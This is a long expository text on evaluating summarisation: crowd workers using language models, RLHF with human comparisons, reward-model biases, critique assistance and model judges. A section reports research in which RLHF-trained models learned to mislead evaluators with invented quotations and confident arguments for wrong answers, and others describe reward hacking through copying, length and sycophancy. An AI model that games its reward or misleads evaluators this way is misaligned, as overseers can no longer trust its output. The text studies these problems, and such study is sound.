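Repeating a Mechanical Turk study exactly may now be impossible, even if the paper includes every detail, because Amazon has decided to close the marketplace. A team repeating the *SCURank* evaluation would have to recruit on another platform, with different workers and different approval records. If the results differed, the team couldn't tell whether the platform or the original study was responsible.

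### Crowd workers who use language models

Anyone who repeats an old crowd study today also risks having workers paste the task into a language model and submit its answer, a problem Gillick and Liu did not have in 2010. Workers are paid per task, so they earn more this way than by doing the work themselves.

In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West measured how many crowd workers used language models to write summaries. They hired 44 Mechanical Turk workers to shorten abstracts of medical papers, a task from an earlier study. They recorded keystrokes to see whether workers typed or pasted their summaries, and trained a classifier to recognise summaries written by ChatGPT. Neither method is enough alone, because a worker might paste in a summary they drafted themselves in another program, or retype one that a model wrote. Combining the methods,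 they estimated that 33% to 46% of the workers had used a language model.

That range does not include the uncertainty from sampling only 44 workers. The 95% margin of error for that sample size is about 14 percentage points, so the true share on the platform could have been between about 19% and 61%. Shortening an abstract is also especially easy to hand to a language model, and Veselovsky and colleagues warn that the estimate may not apply to other tasks.

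A larger follow-up by Veselovsky and others, *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work*, tested countermeasures on a summarisation task. About 30% of workers used a model when given no instructions about it. Asking them not to, and making it harder, for example by disabling copy and paste, cut this by about half. Summaries written with a model were good but resembled one another. However, when workers were asked not to use models, their summaries contained fewer of the keywords that carried essential information.

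These studies measured writing, which crowd workers do in only some summary evaluations. In Shapira and colleagues' version of the Pyramid method, some workers write a list of facts and others check the summaries against it. If several of the writers used the same model, the list would contain the facts that model selected. Any repeated facts would get extra weight even though they came from one source.

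Most evaluation tasks ask only for a number or a choice, so a classifier has no text to examine for signs of model use. Disabling copy and paste into the answer box doesn't prevent model use, because workers have nothing to paste. Researchers can look for suspicious timing, but a worker who waits a few minutes before clicking will look careful. The 30% estimate for summaries can't be assumed to hold for ratings. Workers have less reason to use a model when they only have to click a number rather than write a paragraph, but reading a long article to choose that number takes just as much effort.

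Copied ratings would also distort the usual measures of quality. Suppose the scores of any two honest workers have a correlation of 0.2, and that a model's scores have the same correlation with an honest worker's. If half the workers copy the model's scores exactly, both members of a pair will be copying in a quarter of all pairs, and their scores will match perfectly. The average correlation between workers rises to

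0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.40

Agreement has doubled although only half as many people are judging the summaries. Real models vary their answers somewhat, which would reduce the effect. But a researcher who removes workers for disagreeing with the majority might remove the honest ones.

Attention checks offer little protection against language models, because they catch people who skim and a language model processes the whole text. In *The potential existential threat of large language models to online survey research* (2025), Westwood tested a program that used a language model to answer online surveys. It passed 99.8% of 6,000 standard attention checks. The experiment shows that such a program can avoid detection, but it did not measure how many people use one.

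Planted factual errors are a better test of whether answers are right, but a worker who relies on a model will also pass if the model spots the errors. This is a serious problem for a researcher who wants to know which summary people prefer, because there is no known answer to check against. It may not matter to a researcher who only wants a list of false statements and can check them against the source. The safest way to study preferences is to watch people work, as the Berlin team did with its laboratory participants, although this is much slower than using a crowd platform.

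## Training models on human comparisons of summaries

Flawed judgements can do more harm in training than in evaluation. If a crowd overrates smooth prose, one system gets an undeserved lead in a published ranking, but a model trained on the same judgements learns to write that way. Two papers from the AI company OpenAI show how much can depend on the labellers, the people paid to make the choices that train the model. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) describes a model whose summaries labellers strongly preferred to human ones, although it had mostly learned to copy from the source text. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues supervised their labellers much more closely and got a model that wrote better summaries in its own words.

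### From comparisons to a trained model

Both teams used a method now called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. In the first step, a language model writes two or more summaries of the same text, and a labeller picks the best.

The developer then trains a reward model, a program that takes a text and a summary and returns a single number, r. Training adjusts the reward model until its scores predict the labellers' choices. For two summaries A and B, the predicted probability that a labeller prefers A is σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a lead of 2 points gives 88%. The loss, which training makes as small as possible, is

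loss = −log σ(r(preferred) − r(other))

The loss is 0.13 if the preferred summary scores 2 points higher than the other, 0.69 if the scores are equal, and 2.13 if the preferred summary scores 2 points lower. The reward model therefore improves most by correcting cases where it scores the rejected summary much higher. Ziegler and colleagues asked labellers to pick the best of four summaries, so their reward model predicts which of the four they chose. With only two summaries, their formula is the same as this one.

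In the last step, the language model writes new summaries, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring summaries more likely. No person reads most of these summaries. To stop the language model from drifting into strange text that happens to score well, the developer subtracts a penalty:

R = r − β × log(π / ρ)

Here π is the probability that the model being trained would write this summary, ρ is the probability that the starting model would, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If training has made a summary 100 times as likely and β is 0.05, the penalty is 0.05 × log(100) = 0.23 points. When Ziegler and colleagues left out the penalty in a related task that rewarded cheerful continuations of a story, the model produced strings such as "easily easily easily!"

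### A model that learned to copy

Ziegler and colleagues started from GPT-2, a language model with 774 million parameters, and collected 60,000 labels each for Reddit posts and CNN/DailyMail news articles. The human references for the Reddit posts were the short summaries, marked "TL;DR" (too long; didn't read), that many users add to the end of long posts. The labellers worked through Scale AI, a labelling company. The researchers gave the company written instructions and about 100 comparisons they had labelled themselves.

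Labellers preferred the trained model's summary to the human reference for 96% of Reddit posts and 84% of news articles. But the model copied whole sentences from the source 71% of the time on Reddit and 98% of the time on news, although nothing in its design required copying.

The model varied what it copied. It began its summary with the article's first three words for 78% of news articles, but for only 1.4% of those that opened with a label such as "Winner:". GPT-2 also tended to skip such openings before any training on comparisons, so the labellers may not have taught it to do this.

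Labellers even preferred a lead baseline, which simply copies the first three sentences of the source, to the trained model's summary, by 55% to 45% on Reddit and 60% to 40% on news. The crowd workers in 2010 had also ranked a lead baseline first.

Ziegler and colleagues call it "perilous" to judge a model with labellers from the same company that supplied its training labels. If the labellers have an odd preference, the model learns it and then scores well for having learned it. The researchers therefore checked the factual accuracy of 30 summaries per collection themselves:

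| Training | Whole sentences copied, Reddit | Whole sentences copied, news | Accurate, Reddit | Accurate, news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons only | 71% | 98% | 26 of 30 | 29 of 30 |
| Human references, then comparisons | 6% | 30% | 11 of 30 | 20 of 30 |
| Human references only | – | – | 8 of 30 | 19 of 30 |
| Neither | – | – | 6 of 30 | 6 of 30 |

The paper's text gives the copying model's accuracy as 90% and 95%, but these counts correspond to 87% and 97%. The sample is small, so 26 out of 30 is compatible with a true rate from about 70% to 95%. Even so, the gap between copying and paraphrasing on Reddit is far too large to be due to chance. The paraphrasing models often swapped names or combined sentences wrongly.

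### Why the labellers preferred copied sentences

Ziegler and colleagues offer two explanations for the copying, which suggest that the labellers did what the researchers had asked. First, copying is the easiest way to be accurate, and the researchers told labellers to penalise inaccuracy but not copying. Second, GPT-2 already copied some of the time, its copied summaries were accurate, and training reinforced this behaviour.

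The other explanation is that some labellers checked whether a summary was copied rather than whether it was good, which is quicker because a copied sentence takes seconds to spot. Ziegler and colleagues suspect this because accuracy alone doesn't explain why labellers so strongly preferred both the trained model and the lead baseline to summaries written by people. They admit they failed to detect and penalise this shortcut.

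For news, Stiennon and colleagues' better-trained labellers also preferred the lead baseline to the references, and anyone who read the articles carefully might have done the same. The researchers examined 143 of these comparisons. In 20 of them, the baseline had won by at least 3 points on a seven-point scale. The reference left out a key point in 13 of those 20 and included information missing from the article in 10. News sites had written the references as highlights for readers who had already seen the headline. The baseline was also 50% longer, but it still scored slightly higher after an adjustment for length (5.68 against 5.54).

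The Reddit result is better evidence of a shortcut. Ziegler and colleagues' labellers preferred the lead baseline to the writer's own summary for 97% of posts, while Stiennon and colleagues report that simple copying of Reddit posts did poorly with their labellers. But Stiennon and colleagues had removed very short reference summaries, which they found were usually poor. Some of the 97% may come from references of a few words losing to the baseline's three full sentences.

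### Agreement between researchers and labellers

If labellers were taking a shortcut, they should have agreed with one another more than with the researchers. Ziegler and colleagues published the figures needed to check this, but the main text of their paper misreports them. It gives the rate of agreement between researchers and labellers as 38% for the cheerful-continuation task and 46% for Reddit summaries, while the appendix gives 44% and 38%. The main text's figures match the appendix's figures for pairs of labellers, so the researchers probably copied the wrong row. On summaries, labellers therefore agreed with the researchers less often than the main text suggests, and less often than they agreed with one another.

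These percentages can't be compared directly with those of Stiennon and colleagues, whose labellers chose between two summaries. Two people guessing agree 25% of the time with four options and 50% of the time with two. Applying kappa's correction for chance puts both studies on the same scale:

| Pair | Ziegler and colleagues, Reddit | Corrected | Stiennon and colleagues | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
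| Two researchers | 61% | 0.48 | 73% | 0.46 |
| Two labellers | 46% | 0.28 | 72% | 0.44 |
| Researcher and labeller | 38% | 0.17 | 73% | 0.46 |

Researchers agreed with one another about equally well in both studies, so the later task was probably not much easier. The labellers' corrected agreement with the researchers, however, rose from 0.17 to 0.46, the same as between two researchers. The correction is imperfect, partly because Stiennon and colleagues left out comparisons in which either person had no preference, which raises agreement.

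The corrected figures also help to separate careless labellers from labellers with a different standard. Suppose everyone applies the same standard, but each person recognises the best summary only some of the time and otherwise guesses. If researchers succeed with probability a and labellers with probability b, corrected agreement should be a² between two researchers, b² between two labellers and ab between one of each. For the 2019 Reddit summaries, a = √0.48 = 0.69 and b = √0.28 = 0.53, so ab = 0.37. That corresponds to raw agreement of

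0.25 + 0.75 × 0.37 ≈ 53%

The observed figure was 38%, with a reported margin of 5 points, so random mistakes by the labellers probably do not explain the whole shortfall. For cheerful continuations, the same calculation predicts 47%, close to the observed 44%. The labellers therefore seem to have shared the researchers' idea of a cheerful text, but not their idea of a good summary. The calculation assumes that the same questions were hard for both groups, and it uses only 100 questions per task.

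Scale AI's quality control may have strengthened this separate standard. The company had a few trusted labellers answer questions, kept the questions on which they agreed, and mixed these into the real work to test everyone else. Freelancers who often disagreed with the trusted labellers lost the work. If the trusted labellers favoured copying, this system would have removed freelancers who didn't.

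The calculation predicts that a researcher and a labeller will agree about 73% of the time on Stiennon and colleagues' training data, which matches the observed rate. These figures give no evidence that labellers judged summaries by a different standard from researchers.

### Closer supervision of labellers

Stiennon and colleagues blamed the earlier failure on a gap between what the researchers wanted and what the labellers judged. They recruited people through Upwork and the labelling companies Scale AI and Lionbridge, and gave them paid training that explained some of the researchers' own choices. They kept only those who worked fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough. Labellers could ask questions in a shared chat room, and the researchers held office hours and occasional video calls to discuss disagreements.

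Labellers earned an hourly wage, however many comparisons they finished. Paying per task gives people a reason to look for shortcuts, and hourly pay largely removes it. Labellers also had to write down what they understood from each summary before reading the post, which exposed ambiguities that are easy to miss after reading it.

The paper highlights that labellers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, while researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. The difference is within the margins of error and comes from one set of comparisons between summaries by a single small model, so it doesn't show that labellers were better judges than the researchers. Across the training data as a whole, labellers and researchers agreed 73% of the time. Since the researchers had trained and selected labellers to agree with them, the figure measures how well the researchers passed on their own standard,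 not whether other readers would share it.

Two researchers agreed about 80% of the time when comparing a model's summary with a human-written one, but only about 65% of the time when both summaries came from the same model after reinforcement learning. When they discussed a comparison first, agreement rose to about 95%, but their judgements were no longer independent.

A model with 1.3 billion parameters trained on these labels beat the human references in 61% of comparisons, while a model ten times its size trained only to imitate human references beat them in 43%. The larger of the two models trained on comparisons, with 6.7 billion parameters, did better still, without copying more from the posts. Measured by shared word pairs, its summaries overlapped with the posts by 46%, compared with 49% for a model of the same size trained only to imitate references.

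### What else changed between the two studies

It is tempting to conclude that better labels cured the copying. But the second team changed many other things at the same time:

| | Ziegler and colleagues | Stiennon and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Task for labellers | Best of four | Better of two, with a confidence score |
| Collection of labels | Continuous, during training | In large batches |
| Size of model | 774 million parameters | 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters |
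| Starting model, main result | GPT-2 | Model already trained on human summaries |
| Training texts | Reddit posts and news | Reddit posts, filtered for quality |
| Length of summaries | 55 to 75 tokens | Under 48 tokens |

A token is a word or part of a word. The later study used about 65,000 comparisons, almost the same number as the earlier one, so the quantity of data is not the explanation.

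The different starting model could also explain much of the drop in copying. Ziegler and colleagues also trained a version that had first learned from human summaries, and it copied whole sentences on Reddit only 6% of the time, even with labels from the original labellers. Stiennon and colleagues would probably have seen much less copying from that change alone. But Ziegler's version was accurate on only 11 of 30 posts, so changing the starting model and keeping the old labels was not enough to produce good summaries. The bigger models that Stiennon and colleagues used probably helped with accuracy.

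The change in how labels were collected may also have mattered. Ziegler and colleagues collected labels during training, so some of a poor labeller's choices had often been used to train the reward model before anyone noticed the problem. Stiennon and colleagues collected labels in batches, which left time to check them before training.

Neither team trained the same model twice on the same posts, once with each group's labels, which would have been a cleaner experiment. The agreement figures show that the second group's labels were closer to the researchers' own judgements, but they don't show how much of the final improvement came from the labels.

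### Random mistakes

A reward model can learn a great deal from labellers who make many mistakes, provided that the mistakes are random. Suppose a share p of labellers would prefer summary A to summary B if nobody slipped, and each label then flips with probability e. A labeller's recorded choice is A if they preferred A and didn't slip, or preferred B and did:

observed share = p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e = (1 − 2e)p + e

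Subtracting one half from both sides gives

observed share − ½ = (1 − 2e)(p − ½)

As long as e is below one half, 1 − 2e is positive and the better-liked summary still wins. Random mistakes shrink its lead but don't reverse it. The developer pays for them with extra comparisons. The number needed to establish a majority is roughly proportional to s(1 − s) / (s − ½)², where s is the observed share. If 70% of labellers truly prefer A:

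| Labels that flip | Observed share for A | Comparisons needed, relative to no mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 70% | 1 |
| 10% | 66% | 1.7 |
| 20% | 62% | 3.1 |
| 30% | 58% | 7.3 |
| 40% | 54% | 30 |
| 50% | 50% | No number is enough |

Stiennon and colleagues' data fit this explanation fairly well. Taking the most common of three labels raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. If each person independently gives the right answer 83% of the time, two people will agree 72% of the time, and the majority of three will be right 92% of the time. That majority should agree with a researcher, who is also right 83% of the time, in 78% of cases, which is close to the observed 77%.

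Even so, Stiennon and colleagues usually collected one label per comparison and spent the money on more comparisons. They found that low-confidence labels still improved the reward model, though they were less useful than confident ones, and that leaving out the labellers who agreed least with the researchers didn't help.

The formula assumes that every comparison is equally likely to be flipped. If labellers make mistakes mainly when the worse summary is fluent, e might be 60% for those pairs and 10% for the rest. The reward model would then learn the wrong order for the pairs that are hardest to judge.

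### Shared preferences

More data can't correct a preference that labellers share, just as averaging more ratings leaves a shared bias in place. Suppose the labellers respond both to quality, q, and to some other feature, f, such as copying or length. Their choices then depend on

(q(A) − q(B)) + b × (f(A) − f(B))

where b measures how much they like the feature. If A is better by 1 point, but B has the feature and b is 2, the total is −1 and labellers choose A only 27% of the time. A reward model that predicts their choices perfectly will score summaries by q + b × f. Collecting ten times as many labels only makes the estimate of b more precise.

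Reinforcement learning then amplifies the preference. If training finds the best possible balance between reward and penalty, it multiplies the starting probability of each summary by e^(r/β), apart from a scaling factor. Suppose that 10% of the starting model's summaries are long, that long and short ones are equally good, and that labellers choose the long one 57% of the time. A 57% preference corresponds to a gap in reward of log(0.57/0.43) = 0.28 points. The share of long summaries after training would be:

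| Strength of the penalty, β | Share of long summaries |
|---|---|
| Before training | 10% |
| 0.5 | 16% |
| 0.2 | 31% |
| 0.1 | 65% |
| 0.05 | 97% |

A mild preference that is barely visible in a table of labels can therefore determine what almost every summary looks like. In practice, training stops short of this optimum, so these figures are upper limits. Randomly flipping 20% of the labels would reduce the gap in reward, but it could not create one, because if labellers had no preference about length, the labels would still split evenly after the flips.

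Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove a general version of this result. They study sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with a user's false belief, but the proof covers any measurable behaviour. Training makes a behaviour more common if responses that show it have a higher average value of e^(r/β) than responses that don't. The exponential gives high rewards so much weight that a few responses with very high rewards can be enough, even if the typical response with that behaviour scores poorly. The size of the change also depends on how often the starting model shows the behaviour, and a behaviour it never shows can't grow in this way. Such gaps in reward were common in their experiments with real reward models.

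*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) cites an analysis of existing collections of human comparisons, in which Sharma and colleagues found that people were more likely to prefer a response that matched the user's views.

### Length in the 2020 study

Stiennon and colleagues found that labellers shared a preference for longer summaries. When two summaries came from the same 6.7-billion-parameter model trained on human-written reference summaries, labellers chose the longer one 57% of the time. After reinforcement learning, the models wrote summaries close to the maximum permitted length.

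The reward model exaggerated the labellers' preference. Stiennon and colleagues had labellers improve existing summaries with small edits, then checked how often other labellers, and the reward model, favoured the edited version:

| Edit made the summary | Labellers favoured the edit | Larger reward model favoured the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Longer | 88.6% | 89.2% |
| Shorter | 76.2% | 66.0% |

The gap between longer and shorter edits is 12 points for people and 23 for the reward model. Some of the gap for people may be justified, because adding a missing fact can improve a summary more than cutting a spare word. That doesn't justify the reward model's extra 11 points. The main text of the paper gives a slightly lower figure for the reward model on shorter edits, 62.6%.

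Length accounted for part, but not most, of the model's success. Stiennon and colleagues fitted a regression that predicted labellers' choices from which model wrote each summary and the summaries' relative lengths, then used it to estimate win rates for summaries of equal length. The larger model's win rate against the human references fell by about 5 points, to roughly 65%. Length explained about a third of its advantage over the same-sized model trained only on human references.

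This adjustment can't settle whether the preference for length was a bias, because the trained models' biggest gains were in coverage.

### Too much optimisation

A reward model also has faults that its labellers don't share. It is trained on a limited range of summaries, and reinforcement learning can push the language model towards other kinds that score well by accident. To test this, Stiennon and colleagues trained a series of models against an earlier reward model, with progressively weaker penalties for drifting from the starting model. A little optimisation produced summaries that labellers liked more. As optimisation increased, the reward model's predictions of labellers' preference kept rising, but labellers liked the summaries less, and eventually higher scores went with worse summaries.

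Some of the reward models' quirks are easy to trace to the training data. About two-thirds of the Reddit posts were about relationships, and many asked for advice. When the researchers added "What should I do?" to summaries from a forum for embarrassing stories, where users don't ask for advice, the smaller reward model scored the altered version higher about two-thirds of the time, but the larger one did so only about a quarter of the time.

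Optimising too far for ROUGE, the word-overlap metric, also makes summaries worse. In a test where a program wrote many summaries and kept the one with the highest score, quality peaked sooner with ROUGE than with the reward models, and at a much lower level. A reward model trained on people's choices is therefore a better target than ROUGE, though optimising for it too far still lowers quality.

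Labellers can detect this kind of failure because they dislike the result. New comparisons of the trained model's own summaries also help to correct it, which is why both teams kept collecting them. But labellers don't notice a failure that matches a preference they share. Ziegler and colleagues' labellers kept approving copied sentences, so a graph of their approval would have shown only improvement.

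New labels also become less reliable as the model improves. Two labellers agreed 71% of the time about pairs of summaries from the larger model before reinforcement learning and 60% afterwards. Corrected for chance, agreement fell from 0.42 to 0.21, although the second figure has a margin of 6 points. When there is less real difference between the summaries, a shared preference for length or style can decide more of the labellers' choices.

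### Training that makes errors harder to catch

A model trained on human approval might learn to hide its errors instead of avoiding them. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, on questions about long stories and on programming problems, not on summaries. The story task resembles checking a summary because evaluators had to compare a short text with a long source. The model chose one of two answers and argued for it. Experienced readers hired through Upwork then had three minutes to decide whether the answer was right. They could consult the passage, but at about 5,000 tokens it was too long to read carefully in that time.

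Wen and colleagues trained the story model with two different reward models. One had learned from judgements of answers and arguments in this kind of task, and the other from general comparisons of chatbot responses. The programming model earned its reward by passing the two easiest tests for each problem, which imitated how people had checked programs in a pilot study. Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases, but people approved the models' output more often and accepted more wrong answers:

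| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Wrong answers accepted, before | Wrong answers accepted, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, task-specific reward | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, general reward | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The last two columns cover only problems the model got wrong both before and after training, so the evaluators judged wrong answers to the same problems. They didn't put in less effort after training, since they used the full three minutes on the stories and spent slightly longer on the programs. After training, the models invented more convincing quotations and argued more consistently for wrong answers. Crowd workers had also missed more errors in summaries and other texts with an assertive tone.

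In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found serious problems. The reward models for the story task were given the question, the two answers and the argument, but not the story, so they could only reward an argument for sounding right. During training, the language model also received only a short piece of each story, which Chandna and colleagues estimated was too short to settle the question in 86% to 88% of cases.

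They repeated the training for the general reward model with the full stories and a newer language model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. In the original set-up, it had stayed near the 50% expected from guessing. When they cut the stories again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed near chance, so access to the full stories accounts for most of the gain. They didn't repeat the tests with human evaluators or retrain the models for the other two cases.

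The original experiment is therefore poor evidence about well-run training, but it is more informative about training in which the judge can't check the source. Some summary evaluations come close to that. A labeller who skims two summaries without reading the article gives the reward model much the same information as one who never had it. If most labels are like this, the easiest way for a model to get reward is to sound accurate. Chandna and colleagues don't dispute the general risk, and say it has already occurred in commercial systems trained on user feedback.

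### Correcting one bias at a time

Developers can counter labellers' preference for length by subtracting points for length during training. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) found that this can introduce other faults. They trained a small language model to answer general requests, with and without a length penalty. The penalty shortened the answers, but the model also expressed more confidence and made more errors on open-ended factual questions. Without the penalty, its confidence and accuracy did not change.

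Their explanation is that a reward model relies on several features that tend to occur together. When the developer removes the reward for one of them, training pushes the language model towards the others. The usual check can miss this because it tests the corrected reward model on a fixed set of old responses, while the problem appears in the new responses that the language model learns to write. Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published methods for reducing such biases and found that none had enough reported evidence to show that it removed a bias without shifting it to another feature or overcorrecting.

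The same could happen with summaries. If Ziegler and colleagues had only penalised copied sentences, their model might have started producing fluent paraphrases that labellers rarely checked against the post. Lamparth and colleagues recommend examining the retrained model's output and measuring several features at once, including correctness. For a summarisation model, a person would have to compare a sample of its new summaries with their sources, as Ziegler and colleagues did for 30 articles from each collection.

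## Language models as helpers and substitutes for human raters

Comparing summaries with their sources takes a long time, and people miss many errors even when they look for them. A language model could help raters by pointing out possible flaws for them to check. It could also replace the raters and score the summaries at far lower cost. Researchers have tried both, and each time they have struggled to find a standard more reliable than the raters they wanted to improve on.

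### Critiques that help people find flaws

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, tested the first approach at OpenAI. Each summary answered a question about one aspect of a text, such as a story's setting. Labellers wrote critiques that each described a flaw in a summary, and the team trained a language model to imitate these critiques. In one example, a summary gave a medieval kingdom as the setting of a story about a quiet king, and the critique pointed out that the setting was a video game.

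The team then asked labellers to list every flaw they could find in summaries of passages of about 2,000 to 3,800 tokens. For each summary, one labeller worked alone and another saw up to eight critiques from the model, which they could accept with a click, edit or ignore.

Labellers who saw the critiques listed about 50% more flaws and took barely any longer. With critiques, they found at least one flaw in 78% of model-written summaries, up from 54%, and their average rating of these summaries fell from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7. In an earlier trial, labellers spent about six minutes per summary with or without critiques. They found an average of 0.74 flaws per summary without critiques, 1.06 with four and 1.31 with eight.

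These counts could be misleading, because a labeller who accepts a bad critique also adds to the total. Labellers edited only 15.3% of the critiques they accepted. Saunders and colleagues therefore had people write summaries with a deliberate, hard-to-spot flaw, then check whether other labellers had found it:

| | Without critiques | With critiques |
|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws found | 27% | 45% |
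| Listed flaws that the summary's writer judged valid | 73% | 71% |
| Valid flaws listed per summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |

Labellers found two-thirds more of the planted flaws with help from the critiques, although the paper's introduction gives the increase as 50%. The improvement is about 2.5 standard errors, so it is probably not due to chance. But even with help, labellers missed more than half of the planted flaws. The figures also imply that they reported more invalid flaws, up from about 0.23 to 0.39 per summary, so the critiques increased real and false findings by similar proportions.

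Most of the extra flaws were minor, and many were omissions rather than false statements. In the published samples, all five of the model's critiques of one summary about US Secretary of State Mike Pompeo concerned the misspelling "principals".

The critiques helped less with comparisons, which developers usually need when they train models on human feedback. Saunders and colleagues checked each labeller's comparisons against the combined verdict of five unassisted people. Critiques written by people brought a single labeller significantly closer to that verdict, but the model's critiques gave only a small improvement, within the margin of error.

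The standard, a majority vote of five unassisted people, may be partly to blame. If each person has a 27% chance of noticing a flaw, a majority will notice it only 13% of the time. A labeller who noticed it with the model's help would then usually disagree with the majority and be counted as wrong.

### Flaws that the critiques leave out

Saunders and colleagues also trained their model to estimate the probability that a summary contained a flaw. To compare this estimate with the critiques, they had the model write two summaries and chose between them in two ways. The first was to keep the summary with the lower estimated probability of a flaw. The second was to have the model critique each summary, have a person judge whether each critique was valid and how serious the flaw was, and keep the summary that did better on those judgements.

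Summaries chosen using the model's probability estimate were better than those chosen using its critiques, by about the same margin for small and large models. Showing people eight critiques instead of one helped, but still seemed to fall short of the estimate. Some of the information behind the estimate was therefore not reaching the people who read the critiques.

That information could be about the writer rather than a flaw the model could have described. Saunders and colleagues suggest that a model might recognise the style of a writer whose summaries often contain flaws, and estimate a high chance of a flaw without identifying one. This would improve the estimate without giving a rater anything to check.

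### Critiques that mislead

This kind of help is based on the assumption that people find it easier to check a critique than to find a flaw themselves. That assumption has little support from the agreement figures, since labellers agreed about 75% of the time on which of two critiques was more helpful, no more often than they agreed on which of two summaries was better. Saunders and colleagues warn that raters may be unable to tell a misleading critique of a good summary from a good critique of a poor one.

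More critiques increase this risk, because the model wrote them even for summaries with nothing wrong. If a labeller has an independent 5% chance of accepting each invalid critique, eight critiques of a perfect summary give a 34% chance that the labeller accepts at least one.

*STORYSUMM*, published two years later, gives some idea of how often this happens. The freelancers who read GPT-4's list of possible errors flagged 15 (42%) of the 36 summaries in which the researchers confirmed no error. They might have raised some of these false alarms even without GPT-4's suggestions.

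Training could make misleading critiques more common. Saunders and colleagues' model only imitated critiques that people had written, so it was unlikely to produce one that no labeller would have written. A developer who instead rewarded a model each time a labeller accepted its critique would also reward false critiques that sounded right. Wen and colleagues' story experiment suggests that the risk is probably greatest if labellers accept critiques without opening the source.

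One possible safeguard is to show labellers the passage that a critique refers to. When Saunders and colleagues added supporting quotations, labellers saved a little under a minute but did not find more flaws. Highlighting the words that the critique shared with the text saved almost as much time.

### Judging a book one step at a time

Critiques are less practical when the source is a novel, because the rater may not have time to read it. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) found that their labellers took more than 12 hours on average to read a book, so they divided the task into steps that a labeller could judge in minutes.

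A program splits the book into about 200 passages of roughly 600 tokens, and the model summarises each one. The program then joins these summaries in groups of 10 to 13, and the model summarises each group. Two more rounds usually leave a single summary of the book. The model is also given earlier summaries from the same level, which provide some idea of the story so far.

Wu and colleagues trained the model on labellers' choices between two summaries of the same step. Each comparison of passage summaries took about two minutes when a labeller read the passage once and made three comparisons. Wu and colleagues instructed labellers to judge how good each summary was for its length, to avoid the preference for longer summaries in OpenAI's earlier study. They report that length then had no significant effect on the quality ratings.

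Labellers judged each summary only against the text the model had received at that step. Above the lowest level, that text was the model's own earlier summaries, so a labeller could approve a summary that repeated a false statement from the level below.

In *Pride and Prejudice*, for example, a character asks for the heroine's hand, and the rest of the chapter makes clear that he wants a dance. The model was given only a short passage and wrote that he had asked for "her hand in marriage". A labeller at the next level would see the marriage proposal in the input and have no reason to object. If a later summary correctly mentioned a dance, the labeller would have to mark it as an error.

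Even small error rates add up over several steps. If each step has a 5% chance of distorting an important fact, the fact has about an 81% chance (0.95⁴) of surviving four steps intact, although labellers would find 95% accuracy at every step.

The method can also lose a theme that no single passage makes prominent. Wu and colleagues give the example of love or resentment that builds through small details, each too minor for a chapter summary. The method can similarly miss an early detail in a mystery novel that becomes important only at the end. Labellers at the higher levels can't notice that such a detail is missing, because the summaries they read don't contain it.

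Wu and colleagues checked the final summaries by having two labellers read each of 40 popular books from 2020, which the model had not seen in training. Each reading took 12 hours, for a total of nearly 1,000 hours. The readers agreed almost 80% of the time about the relative quality of the model's summaries, but they rated these summaries lower than labellers had rated any of the separate steps. Just over 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6 out of 7, and the average score was well below that of human-written summaries.

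Poor lower-level summaries also made the labels less reliable, since labellers agreed with one another less when they found the input summaries less coherent. Wu and colleagues would have liked labellers to consult the original book when an input was confusing or contradictory, but decided against it because their models could process only short texts and it would have complicated the task. Consulting the book would have let labellers correct some of the accumulated errors, but only where something in the input looked wrong, so they would probably still have missed the error about the proposal in *Pride and Prejudice*.

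### Model judges that disagree with themselves

The other approach is to have a language model score the summary, using the source and a rating scale. A language model normally chooses its words partly at random, so the same model can give the same summary different scores. *Rating Roulette* measures this by running three freely available models three times each with identical instructions.

The first test used SummaC, a benchmark that combines six collections of summaries with labels for factual consistency. The table gives the alpha between runs and each judge's balanced accuracy:

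| Judge | Alpha between runs | Accuracy, one run | Accuracy, majority of three runs | Accuracy, randomness off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 0.33 | 59.1% | 61.4% | 58.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | 0.63 | 69.8% | 72.3% | 69.3% |
| Qwen 3 | 0.79 | 79.4% | 80.6% | 79.2% |

Turning off the randomness in a language model judge makes it give the same answer every time, but doesn't make that answer any better. *Rating Roulette* concludes that it makes accuracy worse, though the losses of 0.2 to 0.7 points are no larger than the typical variation between single runs.

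Taking the majority of three runs helped a little, raising accuracy to 80.6%. If Qwen 3's mistakes were independent between runs, the majority would be right about 89% of the time, so Qwen 3 evidently repeats most of its mistakes. Averaging many runs of one model is therefore like averaging many raters who share a bias. Some of the apparent mistakes may also be errors in the labels, since one of the six collections is Falke and colleagues' set of crowd-checked summaries.

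The judges' consistency also depended on which quality they were rating. On *SummEval*, the DeepSeek model and Qwen 3 were fairly self-consistent when rating coherence and factual consistency, but not fluency, perhaps because few summaries in that collection read badly.

Like the models, NIST's assessors and Tang and colleagues' crowd workers were inconsistent when they scored the same summaries again. The *SummEval* raters didn't score the same summary twice independently, so we can't tell whether they would have been more consistent than the models.

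### Agreement with experts and crowd workers

*Rating Roulette* also calculates agreement between the different groups of raters in *SummEval*. These alphas compare individual ratings, not averages:

| Raters compared | Quality | Alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Experts with one another | Factual consistency | 0.80 |
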